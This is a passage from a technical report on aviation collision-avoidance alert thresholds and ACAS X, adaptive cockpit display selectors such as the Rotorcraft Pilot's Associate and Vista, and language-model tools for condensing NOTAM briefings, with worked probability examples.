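- an unsustainable arrival rate at the airport, along with growing traffic and airline scheduling that strained the tower;
- the Army's incomplete safety management system;
- the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations and follow its own safety management system;
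- poor sharing and analysis of data among the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations.

A resolution advisory might still have prevented the collision. PSA trained its crews to follow these advisories promptly, and the NTSB thought this crew would probably have done so. But the inhibit did not put the two aircraft on converging paths, and several other safeguards had already failed by the time only TCAS was left.

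### When an alert is worth raising

Any alerting system has to act on an estimate of danger that may be wrong, and a height limit is a crude way to handle this problem. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of alerting when there is no danger, and C_miss the cost of staying silent when there is. For simplicity, suppose that an alert always prevents the harm and that a correct decision has no cost.

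Staying silent then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false, and so the rule is to alert when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed collision is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert, the system should alert when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, even though a collision is still very unlikely at that level. If an alert prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to 1/501, or about 0.2%.

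A good detector can still produce mostly false alerts because real danger is rare. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. None of these roughly 15,000 close approaches ended in a collision.

For a worked example, suppose that one close approach in 10,000 would end in a collision if nobody acted. A detector correctly flags 99% of the dangerous approaches and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million approaches:

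- 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

The crews receive 10,098 alerts, of which 99, or just under 1%, are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 false alerts, and only 9% of all alerts would be real.

Yet a 1% chance of collision is about ten times the 0.1% threshold, so each of those alerts is worth raising under the assumed harms of false and missed alerts. The proportion of false alerts therefore cannot by itself show that a system alerts too often. That also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and C_false, the harm from a false alert, grows if frequent false alerts make pilots slower to respond to real ones.

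Blocking every resolution advisory below 900 feet has the same effect as setting the alert threshold too high for any estimate of danger to reach. Two arguments could support the block. An apparent threat near the ground may be less likely to be real, because it may be a parked aircraft. A false command may also do more harm there, because it can turn a normal landing into an abrupt climb through busy airspace. Mode S weakened the first argument but had little effect on the second, which is a reason to test lower limits before requiring them.

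### How ACAS X chooses its alerts

TCAS II, the version that gives resolution advisories, uses fixed rules for time, distance and altitude that produce many nuisance alerts in ordinary traffic. An aircraft in level flight may receive a resolution advisory because another is climbing or descending quickly towards it, even if the other will level off 1,000 feet away. Pilots who are safely keeping apart by sight also receive these advisories, because TCAS does not allow for the smaller vertical gaps normal in that case.

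ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, applies the comparison of costs one second at a time. Its core method is dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. The design has three main ingredients:

- A *state* describes the encounter at one moment. For the vertical logic, it includes the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are horizontally close, and the advisory already on display.
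- An *action* is either silence or one of the available advisories, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off".
- A *cost* is a penalty that engineers assign to an outcome. A near-collision has a very large cost. Issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it has a much smaller one.

The designers also specify a probabilistic model of how one state leads to the next. It allows for pilots who respond late and aircraft that change vertical speed unexpectedly.

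The calculation starts at the moment when the aircraft are horizontally closest. If the height difference is then too small, the state gets the cost of a near-collision. The program steps back one second and works out the expected cost of each action in every possible state, using the values it has just calculated. It then steps back another second, and so on. In symbols, the lowest expected cost J of a state s is

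J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here a is an action, c(s, a) is its immediate cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′ a second later. The sum covers all possible next states.

Unlike the simple threshold, this calculation includes the option of waiting. In a made-up example, a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 units and an alert carries a penalty of 10. With 30 seconds left, silence might have an expected penalty of 5 units, because a later alert could still resolve most conflicts. Alerting now might have an expected penalty of 11 units, 10 for the alert and 1 for the remaining risk, so ACAS X would stay silent. If the aircraft were still converging ten seconds later, the expected penalty might be 40 units for silence and 15 for an alert, so ACAS X would issue the alert.

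Engineers do all this on the ground and store the results in large tables. In flight, measurement errors make the exact state uncertain, so the computer estimates several possible states and gives each a probability. It looks up the penalty for every action in each of those states, weights the penalties by probability, and selects the action with the lowest average. The tables do not change in flight, so engineers can search them for dangerous choices beforehand.

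Designers write the structure of ACAS X's model and the penalties it uses, and an algorithm calculates the best action from them. The NTSB's phrase "probabilistic models based on machine learning" is a loose description, because the system does not learn by imitating examples of good alerts or from the flights it protects. Engineers have used statistics from recorded air traffic to help build and test the models, and researchers have separately trained neural networks to approximate the tables of the version for drones, but the table-based system is not itself a learned one. If an alert seems wrong, an engineer can trace it to a penalty, an assumption in the model or a bad measurement.

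ACAS Xa also receives ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position and velocity. Broadcasting the signal is called ADS-B Out, and receiving it is called ADS-B In. ACAS Xa checks the broadcast data against transponder replies and can still use the replies to issue alerts if the broadcast data are invalid.

According to the NTSB, which cites a 2021 ICAO paper, FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. The studies used real encounters in simulations to compare the two systems' collision-avoidance results. ACAS Xa is not yet in use, so these figures are predictions of how it will perform in service. A system can give fewer alerts and still improve safety because most alerts are false. If a new system removed 65% of the 10,098 alerts in the example above but kept all 99 real ones, the share of real alerts would rise from about 1%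 to 2.8%.

### What a lower limit would have changed

Lincoln Laboratory also simulated the Washington encounter for the NTSB, running each combination of equipment at least 100 times with different surveillance errors. Because the simulation did not represent the size of the aircraft, the laboratory counted near midair collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It estimates that an actual collision is about a tenth as likely as a near midair collision.

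| Equipment | Resolution advisory limit on the jet | Result compared with current TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet | Lowered to 300 feet | Risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Unchanged | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Lowered to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet | Unchanged | Risk more than 50% lower |

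The height limit mattered more than the new algorithm in this encounter. With the old limit, ACAS Xa could give only an earlier traffic advisory, and the simulated pilots did not manoeuvre on traffic advisories. Lowering the limit on the existing TCAS removed most of the risk, and the better logic of ACAS Xa reduced it further.

ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, helped even with the jet's limits unchanged because it could give commands to the helicopter's crew. Its standard is still a draft. The version tested stopped alerting below 200 feet, so it could not help in some runs. Lincoln Laboratory expected a significantly larger benefit if that limit were lowered to 100 feet.

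These results assume that pilots always obey a resolution advisory, starting five seconds after it sounds. A real crew making a low turn at night might respond later. The simulations also cover a single encounter that ended in a collision, so they measure the benefit of alerting at lower heights but not how many safe landings those alerts would interrupt. To find out, evaluators would need to run the same logic on many ordinary approaches.

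The NTSB separately simulated a traffic display with ADS-B In. The jet's crew would have heard the first alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending," 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the TCAS alert, and a second alert 35 seconds before the collision. These alerts give the traffic's position, so pilots don't have to search the display for it, but they do not command a manoeuvre. Incorrect transponder settings prevented the helicopter from broadcasting ADS-B Out, but ground radar was tracking it, and ground stations could have relayed its position to a jet with the right receiver.

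### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether ACAS Xa could use lower limits for both traffic and resolution advisories and, if the lower limits are shown to be safe, to require them on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. The board also wants ACAS X on new and existing airliners, ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once its standard is ready, and ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast ADS-B Out. It wants traffic advisories to announce where the other aircraft is and traffic symbols to show which way it is moving.

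Adoption of ACAS Xa has been slow even without a change to its limits. European regulators did not recognise the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that they could not certify in Europe. The FAA has not certified new TCAS designs since March 2022, but manufacturers can still build existing ones, and no rule requires airlines to switch.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House's alternative, the ALERT Act, at that time included a feasibility study of lower inhibit heights. The NTSB objected that the ALERT Act would send the study's results to a rulemaking committee and did not fully implement the NTSB's recommendations. It also objected that the bill required some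 aircraft only to be "capable" of receiving ADS-B In.

After House lawmakers amended the bill, the NTSB revised its view and said the bill met all 50 recommendations, according to Reuters' *House Panels Advance Sweeping Aviation Safety Bill* (2026). The Air Line Pilots Association still wanted a full ADS-B In system on commercial aircraft, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. The House passed the bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. Victims' families objected that the bill relied on technology that was not ready for the market, and they expected requests for waivers and delays, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

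On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a compromise that would require airliners and other civilian aircraft to carry systems that help pilots locate nearby traffic. Lawmakers had not settled the provisions for military aircraft, though Cruz believed the bill could pass by the end of the year (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). Requiring ADS-B In would give crews earlier and more specific traffic alerts, but would not by itself lower the 900-foot limit on resolution advisories.

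## Displays that change with the pilot's task

A fixed height limit silences collision alerts regardless of what the crew is doing. Some other selectors estimate which task the pilots are working on, show the information for that task and remove the rest. Bennett (1997), in *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, describes the goal as anticipating what users need and providing it without a request. This saves the pilots a search unless the estimate is wrong, in which case they get a display for a task they aren't performing.

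### From flight phase to task

The simplest way to estimate the pilot's task is by the phase of flight. ECAM selects its system page this way, and some business jets also select checklists and controls by phase. The touchscreens on the Symmetry flight deck of Gulfstream's newer jets, for example, show items suited to the current phase, a feature the company markets as Phase-of-Flight intelligence. The computed phase should rarely be wrong on a normal flight, and pilots can learn when the display will change.

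Flight phase is a poorer guide to what pilots need once the flight stops being normal. If a crew finds a fault at 5,000 feet after take-off and decides to return, the aircraft is still climbing, so a display driven by phase offers climb information while the pilots need the approach chart and the landing distance. The crew can usually open the right page by hand, though this takes some time and attention. If the phase also controls which alerts are inhibited, as on the Qantas A380 whose running engine kept some alerts hidden after landing, the crew may have no way to bring up the hidden alerts.

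In 1986, the US military's research agency DARPA and the Air Force began the Pilot's Associate programme, which aimed to estimate a fighter pilot's task more precisely. Mosier and colleagues describe it as a group of programs that assess the situation, plan responses, infer what the pilot intends and choose displays to match. In one simulation, the associate detected a failed fuel transfer and traced it to a stuck valve. It then moved the valve, as the pilot had authorised before the mission, and reported what it had done.

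Pilots could not correct the associate's estimate of the situation or of their intentions. If they disagreed, they could only ignore its suggestions, so a wrong estimate could keep affecting the display. In simulated missions, they generally liked how it managed information and felt that it reduced their workload. But when priorities changed quickly, which is when pilots most need help, their workload rose as they handed tasks over to it.

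### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million research programme, adapted the concept for a two-seat attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) explains how the programme's selector, the Cockpit Information Manager, works and what pilots thought of it.

People supply most of the knowledge in the selector. Before a mission, engineers build a network of the tasks the crew might perform, with the conditions that start and end each one. They also record which information each task requires, how important each item is, and which symbols, tones or pages can convey it. Army helicopter crews train on detailed procedures, so such a network is easier to write for their tasks than for less structured work.

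Some tasks start automatically in flight. For example, if the sensors detect an unexpected enemy, the network activates a task called "actions on contact". Because sensors can miss a threat, and those of the time could not detect rifle fire, an intent estimator compares the pilots' behaviour with stored patterns. Evasive turns, a swinging gun and a burst of radio calls may together indicate that the crew is reacting to an enemy, even when the sensors detect nothing.

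Whenever the set of active tasks changes, the manager works out a new cockpit layout. It looks up the information each task requires and assigns it to the available screens, starting with the most important task. It then scores the layout, with penalties for missing required information, items that are not where pilots expect them, too much change to the display, and too high an estimated workload. If there is time, the manager tries other layouts and then chooses the one with the best score. Most recalculations change nothing the crew can see.

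The manager penalizes a layout for several things, including missing information, crowding the screen and moving items around. The layout with the best score may therefore leave out something the task requires, even when the manager has estimated the task correctly.

### An unexpected threat

Miller follows the selector through about two minutes of a reconnaissance mission. The crew is flying towards its objective when an unexpected threat appears. The pilots manoeuvre to avoid detection, scan the area with their sensors and report what they find. They then decide to attack, and afterwards leave the area.

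| Active task | What the selector shows |
|---|---|
| Flying towards the objective | A map of a wide area, mostly ahead, with routes and other navigation symbols |
| Actions on contact | A sensor page, a flight page and a closer view of the map, where threat symbols replace navigation symbols |
| Attack | A weapons page in place of the copilot's flight page, and a window that explains the recommended firing position |
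| Leaving the area | The wide map and navigation symbols again |

The explanatory window lists nine scores for the recommended position and is large enough to cover part of the map. The selector looks for a place where the window hides no threat symbols. If there is none, it puts the window over the least important symbols it can, as close as possible to the window's usual position.

One wrong estimate can affect all these choices at once. If the crew sees the threat but intends to fly past it, and the manager activates "actions on contact" anyway, it may zoom the map in and remove the route the pilots are still following. If the crew is under fire and the estimator does not detect it, the map stays wide and full of navigation symbols, with less detail of the ground the pilots could use for cover.

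To make such errors visible, the designers added four small lighted buttons to each pilot's instrument panel. The buttons show the manager's current estimate of the overall mission context and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. A pilot who disagrees can press a button and enter a different task. This was new in associate systems, and it partly addresses the problem with omissions. Pilots can easily overlook a missing route line, but a crew flying past a threat can see at once that the label "actions on contact" is wrong.

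The buttons do not show how the manager reached its estimate. Mosier and colleagues note that the associate scores information needs on scales from 0 to 10, which is not how pilots assess a situation. A crew can therefore check the task's name more easily than the selector's list of relevant items.

### What eight pilots accepted

Boeing tested the associate with four two-pilot crews in a full mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. The pilots had received an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours of classroom training.

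Every crew flew 14 short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They had the associate in half of the scenarios and half of the missions. In the rest, they had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, but not the software that integrated them and managed the displays. The simulated associate inferred intent only for "actions on contact", and it did not divide tasks between the crew and the automation, which the full design would do.

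The pilots rated the selector's behaviour on scales from 1 to 5, and the researchers had set an average of 3.5 as satisfactory. Three of the four display functions reached that score. On average, the pilots reported overriding or correcting the selector between "seldom" and "now and then", and least often for its choice of symbols. They were less happy with where it put windows and how it adjusted the map, and the developers set out to improve both before the flight tests.

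The associate's recognition of intent was useful but imperfect. Pilots gave an average rating of 4.15, or "frequently", for how often it activated the contact task when it should have. They rated false activations, when the crew intended to continue past the threat, at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The associate also needed to get better at distinguishing a surprise encounter from an attack that the crew had planned. Pilots rated the usefulness of the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4.

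Workload fell from 57 to 46 on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which pilots rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. The difference was statistically significant. The pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective on a five-point scale across four kinds of mission task. They could switch off any display function before or during the full missions, but all eight left everything on.

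Miller suggests that pilots may have tolerated the mistakes because the selector was highly predictable and they could see its estimate of their task. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because no crew flew without the buttons. The display selector may not be the only cause of the workload result, because the crews who had it also had the associate's planning and assessment software. The developers ran the evaluation and had not finished analysing the performance data. Above all, the ratings do not measure recall, because pilots cannot rate omissions they did not notice.

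The flight tests added little on these points. Boeing (1998) announced six months of tests on an Apache Longbow helicopter, and Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 successful sorties over two months at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground, along with more than 44 demonstration flights. The equipment could therefore operate in a real helicopter, but these counts don't measure how often it chose the wrong display. Lopez later reported in FlightGlobal that the Army planned to install the associate in upgraded Apaches.

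### Intent or error?

German researchers developed a related assistant for civil flying, the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY). It uses the flight plan and a model of normal procedures to work out what the crew should be doing, then compares this with what they do. If the two differ, CASSY has to determine whether the pilots made a mistake or changed their minds. It warns them of a mistake, but adapts the plan to a deliberate change. It can communicate by synthetic speech and speech recognition as well as on screen. Its successor, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), extended the approach to military transport flights, where crews also have to fly low and deal with threats.

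If CASSY interprets a deliberate change as an error, the crew gets a nuisance alert and can reject it. Interpreting an error as a deliberate change is more dangerous. When a pilot turns the wrong way, CASSY may infer a new plan, and it would then give no alert and adapt its displays to the wrong turn. An assistant that follows the crew's intentions closely is therefore less able to catch their errors.

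A more recent example is the Digital Copilot, which the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, developed for pilots who fly small aircraft alone. Mosier and colleagues count ten algorithms for inferring the pilot's intent and 25 forms of help, such as reading out an airport's recorded weather and runway information as the aircraft approaches. Early simulator tests suggested that it could reduce workload, but some pilots worried that it would misread their intentions or speak at a bad moment. A mistimed voice message is easy to notice, but it can mask a radio call.

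### Showing what could change the decision

Even when the task is known, designers still have to decide which items to show on the screen. Another approach is to choose items by how much each would improve the decision at hand. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Matthew Barry of NASA worked on this approach for the flight controllers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first published in 1995) sets out the mathematics.

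Their method needs a model that calculates the probability of each possible fault from all the sensor data. It also needs a utility, a number for how good the outcome would be, for every combination of action, fault and delay. The operator sees only some of the data, so the computer assesses whether adding an item to the display would lead the operator to a better action, after allowing for the time it takes to read.

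Let H be a possible state of the system, such as a particular fault. Let a₁ be the action that the operator would choose from the present display, after a delay of t₁, and a₂ the action they would choose with the extra item, after a longer delay of t₂. The net value of showing the item is

V = Σ P(H | all data) × u(a₂, H, t₂) − Σ P(H | all data) × u(a₁, H, t₁)

Here u is the utility, and each sum covers all possible states. Both halves use the probabilities based on all the data, because these are the computer's best estimate of what is really happening. The selector shows the item if V is greater than zero.

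A made-up example shows how this works. A gauge indicates low oil pressure. Based on that gauge alone, there is a 70% chance that the engine is losing oil and a 30% chance that the gauge is faulty. A second reading, which is not displayed, is normal. With both readings, the chance that the engine is losing oil falls to 10%, and the chance that the gauge is faulty rises to 90%. Shutting the engine down has a utility of 60 in either case. Keeping it running has a utility of 100 if the gauge is faulty and 0 if the engine is losing oil.

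- With the first gauge only, keeping the engine running appears to be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. The crew would shut it down for 60.
- With both readings, keeping it running is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the crew would not shut it down.

The second reading therefore raises the expected outcome from 60 to 90, a gain of 30. If each second of delay lowers the outcome by 2 points and the pilot takes 5 seconds to find and understand the reading, the net value is 30 − 10 = 20, and the selector shows it. If the pilot takes 20 seconds, the net value is 30 − 40 = −10, and the selector leaves it out.

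An item that does not change the action has no value under this formula. Suppose the second reading lowered the chance of an oil leak only to 50%. Keeping the engine running would be worth 50, the crew would still shut it down, and the selector would hide the reading. But a pilot who saw the reading would know the diagnosis was uncertain and might later consider restarting the engine. The method can therefore support the immediate choice while weakening the understanding and projection that situational awareness also requires. Designers could include later decisions in the model, but only those they foresee.

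Testing every combination of items is also impractical, because 20 optional items have more than a million possible combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggest testing single items or prepared groups instead. This shortcut can miss items that matter only together. For example, two readings may each leave the decision unchanged when shown alone but reverse it when shown together. A selector that tests them one at a time would hide both.

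The formula above assumes that the operator differs from the expert model only in having less data. For less experienced operators, Horvitz and Barry replace the single chosen action with a set of probabilities for what the person might do. To estimate these, expert trainers took the full model and removed the distinctions a trainee would not know. This took much more work, and Horvitz and Barry considered it better suited to training than to live operations.

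### What happened at mission control

The Shuttle system, called Vista, started with simpler rules. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes its second version, which entered service in 1993. It normally displays a short summary of possible faults for each of the two large manoeuvring engines. When the probability of any fault passes a threshold that the user can adjust, a detailed list replaces the summary. Another display ranks four possible responses, from continuing the engine burn to switching to a backup configuration. The user can override the automatic choices and open any display from a menu.

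Vista also has a freeze setting, which stops the program from updating its probabilities once a diagnosis is probable enough. This is meant for faults that produce clear evidence at first and then begin to look like a different fault. Freezing protects a correct early diagnosis, but if the early diagnosis is wrong, later evidence against it no longer affects the display.

A wrong model could be harder to notice than a wrong threshold. In the oil example, suppose the engineers had left out a common way for the gauge to fail. The computer would overestimate the chance of a leak even with the normal second reading, calculate that the reading could not change the decision, and hide it. The crew would lose the evidence that might have exposed the mistake. One of the options Horvitz and Barry propose would increase this risk, because it searches for the smallest set of data consistent with the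 action the model recommends. They recognised that their models could be incomplete, and wanted later versions to assess their own reliability and identify cases in which a person would know better.

They also proposed a more cautious use of the same calculation. A prototype of the third version coloured the most valuable items instead of removing those of low value. An error in the model would then misdirect the user's attention but would not remove any data.

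Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but give no controlled comparison of their decisions with and without it. Flight controllers also sat at desks and specialised in one part of the spacecraft, whereas pilots have to fly while they read. How disruptive it is for a pilot to read an item depends heavily on what else they are doing.

### Selecting by measured workload

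That cost is one reason to measure the pilot's mental workload. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the amount and form of its guidance in response to signals from the pilot's brain. Sensors on the pilot's forehead shine near-infrared light into the head and measure how much returns, which indicates changes in blood oxygen near the front of the brain. Statistical models then classify working memory, attention and perception each as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

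A language model, Microsoft's PHI-3, receives the last ten seconds of these classifications, along with the pilot's current task and where the pilot is looking. Its instructions include 28 rules for adapting the guidance. It should show an overloaded pilot only essential visual cues, such as a ghostly hand pointing to the next switch, with little or no speech. If the pilot is underloaded, it should add text, speech and background information to hold their attention.

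Eight licensed pilots, only one of whom flew Black Hawks, tried the system by working through nine procedures from a preflight checklist in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter cockpit. Each pilot did the task with the adaptive guidance, with guidance whose form changed at random, and with the checklist alone. An error alarm operated in all three conditions.

| Measure | Adaptive guidance against the checklist alone | Adaptive against random guidance |
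|---|---|---|
| Working memory classed as optimal | More often | More often |
| Attention classed as optimal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception classed as optimal | More often | Less often |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Wen and colleagues claim shorter completion times in their abstract, but the measured difference could easily have arisen by chance. The increase in errors is statistically significant. They suggest that the pilots became complacent and concentrated less when following the tips than when using the plain checklist.

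The improvement in working memory is also weakly supported. The same classifier controlled the guidance and judged the result, so the experiment has no independent evidence that the pilots' mental state was better. Some brain recordings from two of the eight pilots were unusable. The researchers also found that the language model repeatedly confused problems of attention with problems of perception, which made it hard to choose suitable guidance for either.

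Most comments in the interviews, which included five more pilots, were favourable. One participant liked getting the next step without irrelevant details. Another found that after a mistake, the adaptive guidance gave the next action but did not make clear which step to return to. Two experienced Black Hawk pilots thought the system was useful for training, but not for experienced crews in routine operations.

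If the system estimates workload wrongly, it might add speech and text for a pilot who is already overloaded, or remove useful context from one who has time to read it. Workload is hard to estimate from the brain signal. Earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite found that brain activity rises with mental load but falls once the load exceeds a person's capacity, so a weak signal may come from a pilot with too little to do or from one who can no longer cope. The classifiers are meant to distinguish these two states, but the experiment did not check them against an independent measure.

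Even a perfect workload reading would show only how much information a pilot can absorb. The selector would still need to estimate the task correctly to decide which items to keep. In this experiment, the complete checklist stayed available throughout, so a pilot could find anything the guidance left out. A pilot could not do this with a flight display that removed the items themselves.

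## Language models and learned ranking in briefings and assistants

Pilots get much of their information before take-off, when they read a briefing package of route details, weather and NOTAMs (official notices of closed runways and other temporary hazards). Airlines and software companies want to shorten these packages. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write and condense prose, are an obvious tool for this. Developers are also building assistants that search manuals or compare airports during flight.

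### The closed runway on page 8

An incident at San Francisco shows why pilots want shorter briefings. Late on 7 July 2017, a controller cleared Air Canada Flight 759, an Airbus A320 with 140 people on board, to land on runway 28R. The crew lined up instead with a parallel taxiway, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The A320 flew over the first at 100 feet and sank to about 60 feet over the second before it began to climb. Nobody was hurt.

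The airport had closed the neighbouring runway, 28L, at 23:00 and turned off its lights. The pilots expected to see two lit runways side by side. They mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R.

The crew of Air Canada flight 759 had received notice of the runway closure twice. According to the NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), the first notice was on page 8 of their 27-page flight release, on the second page of NOTAMs. The words for "runway" and "closed" were in bold, with a red "NEW" label in front. The second was in a text message with the latest airport information, which the crew received about six minutes before the descent began. The message was 14 unbroken lines of capitals, with the closure at the end of line 8 and the start of line 9. Both pilots remembered reading this message, but neither remembered the closure.

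The NTSB concluded that the presentation of the notice "did not effectively convey the importance of the runway closure information". It noted that people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. But its statement of probable cause put the crew's ineffective review of the NOTAMs first. The NTSB listed Air Canada's presentation as a contributing factor, along with fatigue, expectation, poor coordination between the pilots and their failure to tune a radio aid that would have shown they were off course.

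The volume of notices was part of the problem. *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (2018), a pilot's blog post about the NTSB's meeting, mentions an estimate that the crew would have needed 20 minutes to read and understand all the notices for the flight. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that fear of legal liability leads the authorities to list every notice that could conceivably affect a flight. The board asked the FAA to bring together human-factors experts and publish guidance on how to organise and prioritise such information.

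A program that compared the hours in each notice with the latest arrival time could have moved the closure to the top of this crew's list. The captain said in a later interview that he and the first officer had discussed the closure but given it little weight, because they expected to land before it began. But they were scheduled to land three minutes after it began, and they left the gate 30 minutes late.

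But a filter that kept only notices about the crew's assigned runway, 28R, would have removed the notice that 28L was closed. That notice mattered because the closure changed what the pilots would see through the windscreen, and a filter can't take account of such effects unless its designers or its training examples cover them.

### Where a notice can drop out

A learned briefing tool typically works as a pipeline. The stages vary between products, but a common design parses the notices, retrieves those that seem related to the flight, ranks them and summarises the highest-ranked ones.

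| Stage | What the software does | How a needed notice can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Turns the coded text into fields such as place, facility, status and hours | A wrong field makes the notice look irrelevant |
| Retrieval | Searches for notices related to the flight and keeps a set number | The notice falls just outside the cut-off |
| Ranking | Scores the remaining notices and puts them in order | A low score puts the notice on a page nobody opens |
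| Summary | Condenses the highest-ranked notices into a few sentences | The summary leaves the notice out, or loses the detail that mattered |

The notices are hard to parse because they are so terse. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NOTAM-Evolve*, give the example of approach lights with a "reduced length of 300M". To work out what this means for a landing, a reader has to know that an international standard classes a 300-metre system as basic. The software also needs an up-to-date list of each airport's runways, because otherwise it can attach a correct notice to the wrong runway.

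Many systems retrieve texts by converting each one into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the query, such as a description of the flight, in the same way and keeps the texts whose numbers are closest. If it keeps 20 notices, a needed notice in 21st place never reaches the ranker.

Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to relevance. Liu and colleagues warn that a search about a closed runway may miss the lights and navigation aids that depend on that runway, because nothing in the data tables links them. Their system searches for background facts to interpret a single notice, but a search through many notices has the same weakness. They add a knowledge graph, which maps how aviation facilities relate to one another. A language model first queries the graph, then adds what it finds to the original search. This recovers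 related items only if the graph includes the relationship.

The ranker learns its scores from examples, so it may score kinds of notice that were rare in its training data too low. *Recognition and Processing of NATOM* (2021) describes a classifier trained in two stages, with extra weight on the rare classes to offset the imbalance.

A summary can also fail less obviously, by mentioning a notice but leaving out details the pilot needs. If a model condenses "runway 28L closed 2300 to 0800" to "overnight runway works", the pilot no longer learns which runway is closed or when. The pilot can find those details, or a notice lost in retrieval, only in the original briefing package.

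### How small losses add up

Let r be the probability that a needed notice survives the whole pipeline, and let m be the number of notices the crew needs. If each notice survives independently of the others, the probability that all of them reach the crew is

P(all survive) = r × r × … × r = r^m

The value of r is the product of the shares of needed notices kept at each stage. If parsing preserves 99% of needed notices, retrieval keeps 98% of those, ranking keeps 99% of the rest, and the summary includes 99% of the notices that remain after ranking, then r = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 95%.

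| Survival rate per notice, r | All 4 needed notices survive | All 10 survive | All 20 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 35.8% |

So four nearly perfect stages together produce a tool with an average recall of 95%. At that rate, almost one briefing in five would be missing at least one needed notice if the crew needed four, and two in five would be if it needed ten. To deliver all ten in 99% of briefings, the pipeline would need an average recall of about 99.9%.

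Notices about the same runway resemble each other, so a search that misses one will probably miss another. The formula treats notices as independent, so complete briefings are more common than it predicts at the same value of r. In the extreme case, where all the needed notices survive or disappear together, a 95% survival rate gives complete briefings 95% of the time, and the other 5% contain none of the needed notices. A crew that loses every notice about a runway is less likely to suspect a gap than one that loses a single notice out of several. A developer who reports only average recall hides this difference, because the average number of missing notices is the same whether or not notices are lost together.

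### What researchers have measured

Most published accuracy figures for NOTAM models are for the parsing stage. Liu and colleagues built a test collection of 10,000 notices from worldwide traffic in 2024. Two expert dispatchers independently filled in the correct fields for each notice, including facts that the text only implied, and a third settled their disagreements. An answer counts as correct only if every field matches exactly.

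The researchers then trained a language model in rounds. In each round, the model answers the training notices, and the program compares its answers with the experts'. The program then trains the model on the correct answers, and afterwards on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, with growing emphasis on the notices the model most often gets wrong. In use, the system rewrites each notice in five ways, interprets each version and takes the majority answer. Voting raised accuracy by 5%, according to the paper. Voting can correct an occasional error, but not one that affects all five versions.

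The finished system was 30.4 percentage points more accurate than the untrained model. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the untrained model must have got at least one field wrong in at least 30.4% of the notices. This suggests that using a general-purpose model on a briefing package without further work is risky.

It is not an omission rate, because one wrong time counts as a failure even if the pilot would still see the closure, and because the model receives every notice, so the test can't measure what a search would have missed. The method also stops training once accuracy on the test notices reaches a target, so those notices help to choose the final model, which probably inflates the results somewhat. *Knots* (2025), another expert-annotated collection, also concerns the interpretation of notices. To estimate r, researchers would need complete briefing packages in which experts had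 marked every notice that a particular crew needed.

### Briefing tools and assistants

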